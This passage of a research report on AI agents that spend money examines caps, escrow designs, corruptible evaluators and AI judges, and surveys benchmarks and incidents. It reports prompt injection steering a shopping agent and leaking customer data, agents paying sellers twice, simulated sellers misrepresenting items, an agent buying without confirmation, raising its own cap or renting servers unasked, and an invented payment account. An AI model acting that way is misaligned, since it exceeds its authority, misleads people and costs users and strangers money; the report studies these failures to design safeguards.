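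The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to set firm-wide limits, block orders that would exceed them, and have controls against duplicate orders. Knight did not compare the orders leaving its system with those coming in. That comparison would have revealed that it was sending out millions of orders for 212 customer requests. A payment provider could similarly compare an agent's purchases with the tasks its user set, which would give it a reason to stop the purchase of the second desk even if the daily cap were $5,000.

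## Whether escrow can replace the chargeback

A spending cap limits how much an agent can waste, but it doesn't recover what the agent has spent. A chargeback can, but only after the merchant has been paid. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until the seller meets agreed conditions, so a buyer can get a refund even on a blockchain. Nakamoto suggested escrow to protect buyers in 2008, and several projects now offer versions of it for AI agents.

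### The auth-capture scheme

x402's basic "exact" scheme pays the seller directly, but its auth-capture scheme can place an escrow contract in between. A1igator (2026), in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, proposed it in March on behalf of x402r, a project that works on refundable x402 payments. The x402 Foundation's repository has included the specification since 13 May 2026.

The scheme uses the contract from Base's *Commerce Payments Protocol*, which Coinbase and Shopify launched for ordinary online shopping. It copies the way a hotel puts a hold on a credit card and collects the money later. The agent signs terms that fix the seller's address, the currency, the maximum amount, the deadlines, and the operator, which is the party allowed to move the money. Five operations can follow:

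1. **Authorise.** The operator uses the agent's signature to move the money from the buyer's wallet into escrow.
2. **Capture.** The operator pays the seller from escrow, all at once or in parts.
3. **Void.** The operator returns whatever it hasn't captured to the buyer.
4. **Reclaim.** If the capture deadline passes, the buyer can take back the remaining money without the operator.
5. **Refund.** After a capture, the operator can still return money to the buyer.

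The signed terms set separate deadlines for authorising, capturing and refunding. A refund is the least certain of the three ways to get money back, because the captured money has already left escrow. According to Base's *Refund a Payment*, the money for a refund normally comes from the operator's own wallet, so the operator has to be willing and able to pay.

The scheme's main weakness is the operator's power. *Scheme: authCapture*, the specification, calls this party the capture authoriser and allows it to be the facilitator or a smart contract. The seller's server chooses it. The buyer's signature prevents anyone from switching operators or redirecting the payment, but the buyer can't order a void or a refund. An operator that favours the seller could capture the money a second after authorising it. The right to reclaim protects the buyer only from an operator that does nothing. x402r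 therefore adds a period for requesting refunds and an arbiter for contested payments.

Sellers can also use auth-capture in a single step, which sends the money straight through to them.

| | "exact" | Auth-capture with a hold | Auth-capture in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money goes first | The seller | The escrow contract | The seller |
| Who can return it | The seller | The operator, or the buyer once the capture deadline passes | The operator |
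| Until when | No deadline | Any time before capture, then until the refund deadline | The refund deadline |
| Who ends up with the money if nobody acts after the first step | The seller | The buyer, who can reclaim it | The seller |

If the agent had bought both desks through auth-capture with a hold, the user could have asked for a void before the shop shipped the second one. The contract's rule against processing the same signed payment twice wouldn't have stopped the duplicate, because the agent would have signed a new payment for each order.

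Many agents probably can't use auth-capture, the escrow scheme, yet. In June 2026, x402's *Payment Schemes* didn't include it, listing only "exact", a scheme for charging by usage and another for batching small payments. Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme* gave developers the same three choices in August. Base's *Accept Payments* explains how to use escrow for ordinary purchases, but its section on agents covers only the other three schemes.

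### Deciding whether the work was done

Escrow helps only if someone can tell whether the seller has earned the money. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for escrow between agents, gives that decision to an evaluator. After a client funds a job and a provider submits the work, only the evaluator can release the payment or reject the work. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, the client gets the money back.

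This arrangement stops a client from taking the work and withdrawing the payment, unless the client is also the evaluator, which the draft allows. Even a provider who did everything right goes unpaid if the evaluator is offline.

| Who decides | What they or it can check | How someone could corrupt the decision | How the decision could be mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arbiter | Anything the two sides can document, including quality | Bribe the arbiter, or be the arbiter and pose as a buyer | The evidence is incomplete or the arbiter misreads it |
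| Platform's evaluator | Whether the work fits the job's written terms | Bribe the evaluator, or secretly control it | It approves without checking, or never answers |
| AI judge | The text or files it receives | Put persuasive text in the work | It misjudges quality, and may repeat the error across many jobs |
| Automatic proof | A condition that software can test, such as a file's contents or a usage count | Tamper with the data that goes into the test | The test passes but doesn't measure what the buyer wanted |

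Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) limits what a corrupt arbiter can do. The arbiter can send a payment only to a refund address the buyer named in advance. After a fixed period, the seller can withdraw the money without the arbiter's consent. But an arbiter could still buy a pair of boots through another wallet, approve a refund to itself and keep the boots.

Human judgement is also expensive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes to use less of it by presuming that every job succeeded unless the buyer objects within a set period and posts a bond. A panel of human experts or AI agents would hear the disputes that software couldn't settle. Presuming success saves money on jobs that go well, but a user who reads the agent's log once a month would miss a one-week deadline for objecting.

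Platforms can instead assign another agent to evaluate the work. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to corrupt such an evaluator. A provider can bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker can fill the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or insert a malicious evaluator by getting a transaction processed before the genuine assignment.

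Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, calculate how large a deposit would deter bribery. Suppose a payment needs t approvals, each evaluator posts a bond b, and an evaluator who gives a false approval loses the bond with probability q. The bribes must then total at least tqb on average. If the attacker stands to gain g, bribery doesn't pay as long as

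b > g / (tq)

For a $500 job with three approvals and a 10% chance of punishment, each evaluator would need a bond of more than $1,667. The three would together lock up over $5,000 to protect $500. The bond also deters bribery only if someone can prove that an approval was false, which is difficult for a logo or a market report. Without a bond, an evaluator risks only its future business, and a newly created identity has little of that to lose.

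AI judges are cheaper, but their mistakes can lose people money. Sun and colleagues had 14 language models judge the same 120 answers, which people had already rated for helpfulness from zero to four. They counted the 48 rated three or higher as good and the other 72 as poor. Qwen3.6 Plus, a hosted model, approved 16 of the poor answers and rejected 25 of the good ones. The much smaller Qwen3.5 2B withheld approval from only four good answers but approved 57 poor ones. Stronger models may do better, and a judge might make fewer mistakes on a job with precise terms than on helpfulness, which is partly a matter of opinion.

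Adding a second judge made little difference. Qwen3.5 9B alone approved 19 poor answers. When Sun and colleagues also required approval from Gemma 4 E4B, the number fell to 17, but only because Gemma gave no usable verdict on the other two. Extra judges help less when they make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two.

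A judge can also fail to give a verdict. GLM-5.3 produced no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it reached its output limit before finishing. In an ERC-8183 escrow, each of those failures would lock up the payment until the deadline and then return it to the client, however good the work was.

Automatic checks work much better when the job has one verifiable answer. Sun and colleagues tested the ERC-8183 contract on jobs that asked for the hash of a document. When the contract accepted any verdict from the evaluator's address, it paid for all 12 bad submissions and only eight of 16 good ones. Software that checked the hash stopped all 12 bad payments. Once providers could run that check themselves, the contract paid for all 16 good submissions. Sun and colleagues designed these cases to expose failures, so the proportions don't predict how often real escrows go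 wrong.

Software can also verify some claims about usage. In *TrustedARI*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for companies that resell access to AI models. The buyer's agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the reported token count came from the model provider's response. This lets the reseller charge the right amount without seeing the response. But the system assumes that the model provider is honest, and it can't show that the response was good.

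A "proof" can also be closer to a vote. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes releasing escrow once a group of validators and outside data sources has signed a "Proof of Task Execution". The user has to trust those signers much as they would trust an evaluator.

All these methods compare the provider's work with the job the agent ordered, so escrow, like the chargeback, doesn't catch the error when the agent orders the wrong job. An evaluator for the family's flights would confirm that the airline had issued valid tickets for 19 June and release the $2,000. To catch the mistake, it would also need the user's original request.

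### What escrow saves and what it costs

If 5% of jobs fail and the evaluator catches 80% of the failures, escrow saves the buyer an average of 4% of the price, which is $20 on a $500 job and 0.08 cents on a two-cent data call.

Network fees could easily exceed the smaller saving, because escrow usually needs at least one more blockchain transaction than a direct payment to move the money in and then out. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found a median cost of 0.27 cents for recording a piece of feedback on Base. If the extra escrow transaction costs about the same, the fee is more than three times the saving on the two-cent call, and escrow would be worthwhile only for payments above about seven cents, even with a free evaluator. At the much lower fee that Reppel and colleagues quote, under a hundredth of a cent, most of the saving would remain, but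 only if the evaluator charged almost nothing.

On the $500 job, paying a person $24 an hour to check the work for five minutes would cost $2, and the buyer would still be $18 better off. On a $50 job, the same check would leave the buyer breaking even. Percentage fees grow with the price, so if the platform and the evaluator together charged the buyer 4%, the buyer would save nothing on a job of any size.

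Matching a card's protection with escrow is expensive because the seller has to wait for the money. A card merchant can be paid long before the buyer's 120 days to dispute the payment run out, but escrow guarantees a refund only while it holds the money. If a seller borrows at 10% a year to cover the gap, waiting two weeks for $500 costs $1.92. Waiting 120 days costs $16.44, which is most of what the buyer saves.

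Circle suggests letting sellers withdraw most of their money early and keeping perhaps 5% of their receipts in escrow for refunds. If a seller's balance can't cover a refund, the arbiter can pay it and record a debt against the seller's future receipts. The arbiter would then take on the risk that the seller can't repay, as an acquirer does with cards. It could charge for that risk, which would bring back part of the cost of card payments.

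Wrongly withheld payments may cost more than fees and delay combined. If an evaluator rejects 5% of good work, honest providers lose an average of $23.75 per $500 job, which is more than the buyer saves. In Sun and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6 Plus rejected 78% of the poor answers, close to the 80% assumed here, but also 52% of the good ones. At that rate, honest providers would lose about $247 per job. They would have to charge far more or insist on a right to appeal, which would again require a human arbiter.

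Escrow is most useful for jobs that cost at least tens of dollars, finish within days and have a result that software or a quick human check can confirm. A $500 batch of data in an agreed format would qualify, but a two-cent query is too small and a holiday booked a year ahead takes too long to complete.

### Escrow in the ERC-8004 registry

Feedback records from ERC-8004 provide some evidence of how agents use escrow. ERC-8004 is a protocol that gives agents a public identity on a blockchain and lets others record feedback about them. Xiong and colleagues studied its use on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until 13 May. On Base, 669 of 122,798 feedback records included the identifier of an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments had gone to the same escrow contract.

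That contract belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a blockchain system for hiring agents that is unrelated to OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol. The client's x402 payment funds the escrow, and the provider then does the work. If the job succeeds, the contract pays the provider, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If the job fails or expires, the client gets a refund. Naming an evaluator is optional, so a payment can go through escrow without an independent check of the work.

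The 669 records make up about half a percent of the feedback on Base, and they cover only payments that reviewers chose to mention. They show that agents combine x402 with escrow, but not how often. The concentration results from the design, because every Agent Commerce Protocol job on Base uses the same contract.

A flaw in a shared contract could put the money for every unfinished job at risk at once. This contract is also a proxy, which generally means that whoever controls it can replace its code. Base avoids the risk of replacement by making the code of its own escrow contract impossible to change, but this also prevents anyone from repairing a flaw. According to Base's *Security*, Coinbase's security team and the firm Spearbit carried out five audits of that contract in March and April 2025.

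Outsiders also can't reliably match deposits in the shared escrow to agents, because the deposits carry no job number and the address that receives the payment is typically not the one the agent lists in the registry. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap on Ethereum, where none of the 219 feedback documents they could read contained a job identifier in the fields they searched. A buyer would struggle to check whether a provider's good reviews came from completed work.

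The ratings are easy to fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated, mainly because they traced the reviewers' funds to shared sources. The median agent needed only one more top rating, costing 0.27 cents, to reach a score of 90 out of 100. An evaluator with a high score in this registry could have bought it for less than a cent, so the score is weak evidence that the evaluator would refuse a bribe.

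### Money that never enters escrow

Escrow does not protect a payment that an agent sends straight to a thief's address. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to transfer $500 this way, no contract holds the money and no evaluator sees the transaction. The user could reduce this risk with a wallet that pays only approved escrow contracts. But a thief could pose as a seller, name a second wallet of their own as the operator and capture the payment immediately, so the user's wallet would also need to restrict payments to approved operators.

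Some jobs also require the client to hand over money for the provider to use. Crapis and colleagues give the example of an agent hired to convert one currency into another. Suppose the client supplies $1,000 to convert and pays a $5 fee. Under their design, the fee goes into escrow but the $1,000 goes straight to the provider. If the provider disappears, the client can recover only the $5 when the job expires.

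*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes protecting the larger sum separately. Someone on the client's side must sign before the provider receives it, and an underwriter can insure against specified failures. Once the client has signed, recovering the $1,000 depends on that insurance, because the escrow holds only the fee.

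## How often agents pay wrongly: experiments and incidents

Underwriters who insure agents' payments and users deciding whether to approve every purchase both need to know how often agents pay wrongly. Researchers have tested agents with real and simulated money since 2025, and a few agents have publicly lost money. Models have changed so quickly that results from mid-2025 may be a poor guide to the agents people use now.

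### Twelve models buying data

The most useful recent test is *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026), which gave 12 models 80 tasks each that involved buying data, such as share prices and company filings, on a small budget. The agents paid real USDC over x402 to simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Software compared every payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

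The agents failed 175 of the 960 runs, or 18%. In 119 of those, they made a payment or budget error, such as paying twice or paying more than the listed price. Most of the other failures were wrong answers, inaccurate expense reports or unfinished tasks.

Models varied widely around the average. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only 36. But Luna is far cheaper to run. On the benchmark's separate research questions, its computing cost 1.5 cents per question, compared with $2.20 for Fable. That gives a company offering a free shopping agent a reason to choose Luna.

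Dishonest sellers caused many of the failures. Agents failed 34% of the runs built around traps and about 10% of the rest. The most effective trap was a request to pay again for data the agent had already bought, which worked in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and list prices before each payment, which ordinary software could do for any model.

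However, an agent's mistake can cost the client less than the correct choice. In one task, Sonnet and Opus had each spent 1.2 cents when a seller asked for a second payment for a filing. Sonnet paid another 0.1 cents and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the filing from a different seller for 1 cent, and passed, so its client paid 0.9 cents more. Refusing is still the better habit, because a seller could take much larger sums from an agent that pays twice on request.

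Chen and colleagues also estimate that agents wasted between $21 and $71 of every $100, depending on the model. This estimate mostly reflects the quality of the agents' research. For Fable, the best performer, $19.60 of the $21 was the cost of research answers that lost marks. Nearly all of that $19.60 was for computing, and none of it came from payment errors.

Each model attempted each task only once, with a few cents at stake. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also runs the service that connected the agents to the models, so it has a commercial interest in agents that buy things.

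### Steering an agent towards a product

A dishonest seller can profit without overcharging if it gets the agent to choose its product. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, January 2026) tested this on a shopping agent that used AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers asked the agent for outdoor basketball shoes ten times with honest product descriptions and ten times with a prompt injection in one description. The agent ranked the products sensibly in the honest trials. With the injection, it ranked the attacker's product first all ten times, and in six of those trials the choice clearly contradicted the request.

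In ten further trials, the attacker posed as a customer and tried to obtain other customers' stored details. The agent disclosed them twice.

AP2's signatures did not stop either attack, because both happened before the user signed the cart. But Debi and colleagues measured rankings and leaks, not payments. In the version of AP2 they tested, the user still had to approve the cart and might have noticed the wrong shoes. Ten trials is also a small sample, and two leaks in ten are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%.

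Three months earlier, researchers at Microsoft had found the same model harder to manipulate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or contractors. These agents did complete payments, though with simulated money. Some businesses tried to attract the customers' agents with prompt injection, fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals.

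Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all attempts at manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but the strongest injection in the restaurant market raised the dishonest business's average to 1.6 payments out of three.

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time in one experiment and at most about half the time in another. The attacks, the competing products and the software around the model all differed, and any of them could explain the gap. A failure rate depends on all of these as well as the model, so an insurer couldn't simply look up one rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

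### Bargaining with someone else's budget

Agents in the Microsoft market also made poor choices when nobody was trying to deceive them. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third, which gave the fastest businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers (the value of suitable orders minus the prices paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

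Spending caps and signed mandates would not catch these purchases, because each is within the user's limits. The user may never learn that a better offer arrived a few seconds later.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (June 2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues studied price limits by having nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. One model played the buyer and another the seller. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the buyer should have walked away.

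Buyer agents running on GPT-4o-mini agreed to exceed their budgets in 0.36% of cases, compared with 11.76% for those running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, but it agreed to exceed its budget in 2.73% of cases, more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. No model did so when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the overall rates depend heavily on how many budgets Zhu and colleagues set below that price.

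A wallet with a hard cap would have declined the payments that went over budget. Generous budgets caused a different problem by making agents bargain less. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points larger at the budget level where agents bargained hardest than at the level where they bargained least. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

This is a good reason to enforce a cap in the wallet without mentioning it to the agent. A user who tells an agent that it can spend $600 on a $500 desk may pay $600. The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may bargain better, but hiding the cap has almost no downside for the user.

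### Agents that sell

Agents can also lose money as sellers. In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, most sharply when the agent bought metal cubes and sold them below cost. For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. If an account with those details existed, anyone who followed the instruction would have paid a stranger.

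Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that unprofitable weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, after the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The company had also given the agent better records and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Adding a second agent as a manager helped much less. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts.

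The shopkeeper never had access to a payment interface, and a person checked every purchase, so its improved results are weak evidence about agents that pay by themselves. In a later experiment, Project Deal, Anthropic let Claude agents trade employees' belongings without asking the employees to approve each deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, two of them entirely with Claude Opus 4.5, and carried out the exchanges from only one of the four.

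*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger simulation, which looked for unsafe behaviour in a second-hand market. The researchers ran markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then put one of five models in charge of 20 of those agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In about 15% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed, both sides confirmed completion even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. The share rose to 33% when the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders.

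Some agents also confirmed deals before the delivery date or without inspecting the item. In escrow, a buyer's confirmation often releases the money, so an agent that confirms too early gives up its user's protection while the seller still has the goods.

The simulated platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so it was easy to sell the same item twice. An online shop's stock system would block many of these sales, so the 15% figure probably overstates the risk of buying from a well-run shop. It may be more accurate for informal markets where strangers arrange deals by message.

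### Managing a bank's payments

One of the more encouraging results involves much larger sums. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked ChatGPT's reasoning model to manage a bank's liquidity, the money it has available to make payments during the day. A bank that pays everything immediately may run short when an urgent payment comes up. If it holds back too much, it delays payments other banks are waiting for.

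The November 2025 experiment simulated sudden shortages and competing priorities. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* reports that the agent kept a sensible reserve, limited delays, and put urgent payments first when money was tight, all without special training. The Bank for International Settlements published the study as a working paper, but the conclusions are the authors' own.

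The agent made recommendations but moved no money. Sound advice in simulated scenarios is a better reason to let an agent assist a bank's cash manager than to let it send the payments, because a single transfer between banks can be worth more than everything agents have ever paid over x402.

### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, a programmer and OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL. According to SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, he told it to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent about 5% of the supply.

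Within three days, a user of the social network X asked the agent for 4 SOL, then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send roughly that amount in LOBSTAR but sent all it held, about 52 million tokens.

Pash blogs as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, where he traces the mistake to a software crash:

1. The agent tried to use a tool whose name exceeded a 200-character limit. The model's provider rejected the request, and the conversation could not continue.
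2. The agent's software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation. Because the conversation had crashed, this never happened.
3. Pash started a new conversation and told the agent to read the old ones. From these it picked up its habit of sending tokens to people who begged for money, but not the fact that it already owned millions of tokens.
4. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It then treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it.

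Pash first suspected a prompt injection but concluded that there hadn't been one. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) mentions another theory, that the agent made a decimal or interface error. Pash's explanation fits better, because a misplaced decimal point would be unlikely to send exactly the whole balance.

The size of the loss is hard to establish. Pash puts it at about $450,000, the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000, and the news site ForkLog at about $250,000. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. The higher figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price, but selling 5% of a new token's supply at once would drive that price down. The agent had also received nearly all the tokens for free.

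Publicity from the mistake brought in many traders, and the agent's wallet earned fees whenever people traded LOBSTAR. By the end of the day, according to Pash, the wallet held more than $300,000. The profit made people suspicious, and one reader commented on his post that it sounded like a new playbook for cryptocurrency scams. The money would have been a motive for staging the transfer, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

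Pash had limited the agent's funds to $50,000, but the limit stopped working when strangers added tokens. A $500 cap on each payment would have prevented the transfer only if the wallet could calculate the dollar value of the LOBSTAR tokens. A simpler safeguard would have been to compare the number of tokens going out with the number the agent had just bought.

### A theft and a dozen eggs

In March 2025, an attacker took about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000, from a wallet belonging to AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency on X. Its maintainer said the attacker had broken into the agent's control dashboard and queued instructions to send the money. The failure was in securing the dashboard, and a more capable model might have carried out the same instructions.

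The other incident involved far less money but is closer to everyday shopping. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It used his card to buy a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, including delivery and other charges. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but it didn't do so before this purchase.

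The safeguards would have helped in different cases.

| | Spending cap | Escrow | Reversible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde's gift | Would have stopped it, if the wallet could put a dollar value on LOBSTAR | Little use for a gift, which has no delivery to check, though a delay might have let Pash cancel it | Doubtful, because the agent had permission to make gifts |
| AIXBT theft | Would have limited the loss, if the attacker couldn't raise the cap from the dashboard | Useful only if the wallet could pay nobody except approved escrow contracts | A cardholder could have claimed fraud, but the stolen ether had no issuer that could freeze it |
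| Operator's eggs | Only a cap below $31.43 would have worked, which is too low for most grocery orders | No use, because the shop supplied what the agent ordered | Possible. Fowler had asked for a search, not a purchase, but he had also given the agent access to his account |

For the eggs, a confirmation screen that the agent couldn't skip would have worked better than all three. ChatGPT Wallet now has one.

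### How many payments agents make

To calculate an error rate from incidents, we would need to know how many payments agents make. One widely repeated estimate is 176 million payments totaling $73 million. It comes from Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the cryptocurrency trading firm Keyrock in collaboration with Coinbase and two other companies that build payment systems or tools for agents. The Cryptonomist's *Autonomous AI agent payments hit $73M+ as 176M on-chain buys surge* (2026) gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026.

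The Cryptonomist also puts the average payment at 31 cents, but $73 million divided by 176 million payments is about 41 cents. A typical payment was smaller than either figure. Harvey found a median between one and ten cents, with 76% of payments below 30 cents, so a small number of large payments must raise the average.

Other counts of x402 payments differ widely.

| Estimate | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
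|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | x402 payments, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base only, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026, without wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

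The volume of AI agent payments can be hard to measure, even for a single month. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, using data from x402's own website. Blockchain records showed about $3 million, or $1.6 million after removing wash trades.

All these totals include payments that no agent made, because an ordinary script can use x402 and leave the same record. Ling and colleagues found that 54% of the value on Base came from wallets paying themselves or money circulating within closed groups. The remainder, about $20.3 million, is an upper limit on genuine outside demand. They could trace only $187,861 to identifiable services.

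Hodge tried to separate agents' payments from those made by scripts. After Hodge removed suspicious payments, $25.6 million remained, of which between 0.6% and 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, appeared to come from agents. The method probably misses some agents, since it classifies a wallet as a script if it keeps paying the same price.

At the low end of that range, Lobstar Wilde's single transfer was worth almost three times as much on paper as all the x402 purchases that agents made. The transfer wasn't an x402 payment, but the comparison shows that a loss rate per dollar would be unstable, because including or excluding one unusual gift could change it completely.

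### Why these figures don't give an error rate

Incidents become public when they are large, funny or visible on a blockchain. Few people would report an agent that paid two cents for the wrong filing, and many would never notice. Researchers can't identify such errors from blockchain records alone, because those records don't show what the user wanted. Card purchases leave no public record that researchers could count.

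Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by setting the tasks themselves, but the failure rates then depend on the tasks they choose. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed 22 of Chen and colleagues' 80 payment tasks, or 27.5%. It failed 19 of the 26 trap tasks but only three of the other 54. If one in 100 real purchases involved a trap, the same agent would fail about 6% of the time. That rate would change, though, because dishonest sellers would look for agents that pay twice.

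The experiments also count different things as failures, including a duplicate payment, a manipulated ranking, an exceeded budget and, in the wallet tests, an agent raising its own cap. Averaging their failure rates would produce a number with no clear meaning.

Even the best results come from too few trials to show that failures are rare. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester would therefore need about 30,000 consecutive purchases without a failure to be reasonably confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000, whereas the leading models in the November benchmark attempted 80 purchases each.

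One failure in 80 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.2% to 6.7%. If every failure wasted the full price of a $1,000 purchase, an insurer would need to charge about $2 to $67 per purchase just to cover its expected losses. Card issuers and wallet providers could narrow that range by publishing how many purchases agents make and how many their users dispute, although those figures would miss errors that nobody noticed.

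## What a refund does not restore

An insurance payout, like a refund, usually covers the price of the purchase. Suppose the family's holiday was for a wedding on 13 June, and the agent booked flights for 19 June. Even if the airline refunds the full $2,000, seats for the right weekend might cost $2,900. If the family notices the mistake too late to rebook, they will miss the wedding even with a full refund.

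A reversible payment makes a mistake cheaper for the user. But the agent's decision is low-stakes in Christiano's sense only if it leaves little damage that later good decisions couldn't repair, including damage to other people. A reversal may only move the loss to someone else. It may also leave the consequences of the purchase in place, or come after the agent has used what it bought.

### Who pays for the refund

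Suppose an agent orders $500 of brochures with the wrong date on them, and the printer spends $400 on paper and labour. If the payment stands, the user loses $500 and the printer makes $100. After a successful chargeback, the user loses nothing and the printer loses $400. The $400 of paper and labour is wasted in both cases, and the chargeback only changes who pays for it. A printer that keeps 8% of its sales as profit would need another $5,000 of orders to make up the loss from the chargeback.

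A reversal removes more of the loss when someone else can use the goods. If the desk shop takes back the second desk unopened and resells it, the main loss is the cost of shipping.

A company can also set money aside for its agent's mistakes. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a system for agents that change databases and other business software. The company locks up collateral under a contract that specifies what the agent may change, how to repair a mistake, what counts as evidence and the maximum payout. If the agent deletes too many records, the system first restores a backup. The customer then receives compensation from the collateral for what the backup couldn't fix, such as downtime.

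In simulated database failures, the collateral cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with relying on permissions and backups alone, but it only paid for the damage and did not make the failures smaller. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers, damaged reputations and physical effects from coverage, even if the contract caps the payout. The harm can be many times larger than the cap.

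### Consequences that outlast the payment

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies agents' actions by how far someone can undo them. Exact restoration requires that there is a full record of the earlier state, that the person responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A card payment for a desk meets only the first requirement, because the user needs the shop or the card issuer to return the money, and the shop may already have shipped the desk. At best the payment is "compensable", meaning that a further step can produce an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state at a limited, known cost.

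Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its worst effect. Suppose a snack maker's agent pays $300 to distribute a press release and includes an unpublished recipe. The distributor could refund the $300 and delete the release, but a competitor may already have read it. They treat any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the message. They would never let an agent make one without approval, regardless of the price of the press release.

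Some of the people affected can't get a refund because they never paid for anything. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system would let it do. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the stranger's place. The paper found no effective repair in 42 of 695 cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a mistaken business order can affect a competitor's revenue and, if the item is critical to safety, the workers who depend on it.

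Undoing a mistake can also cause new damage. In eight of their tests, Waghmare and Sufi restored the saved copy of a file after an agent had edited it and someone else had changed it further. Every restoration erased the later work. Chargebacks could have a similar effect. If a business disputes a month of server fees because its agent rented too many servers, the hosting company might suspend the whole account, including the servers the business needs.

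Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back what an agent had done.

### Computing power and hired help

With some purchases, the main risk is what the agent does next. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* describes an agent that rented Amazon servers to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise internet routing. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. The agent had also built a website about how people behaved in the network's chat channel. Cancelling the bill would have helped the operator but not the people the website described.

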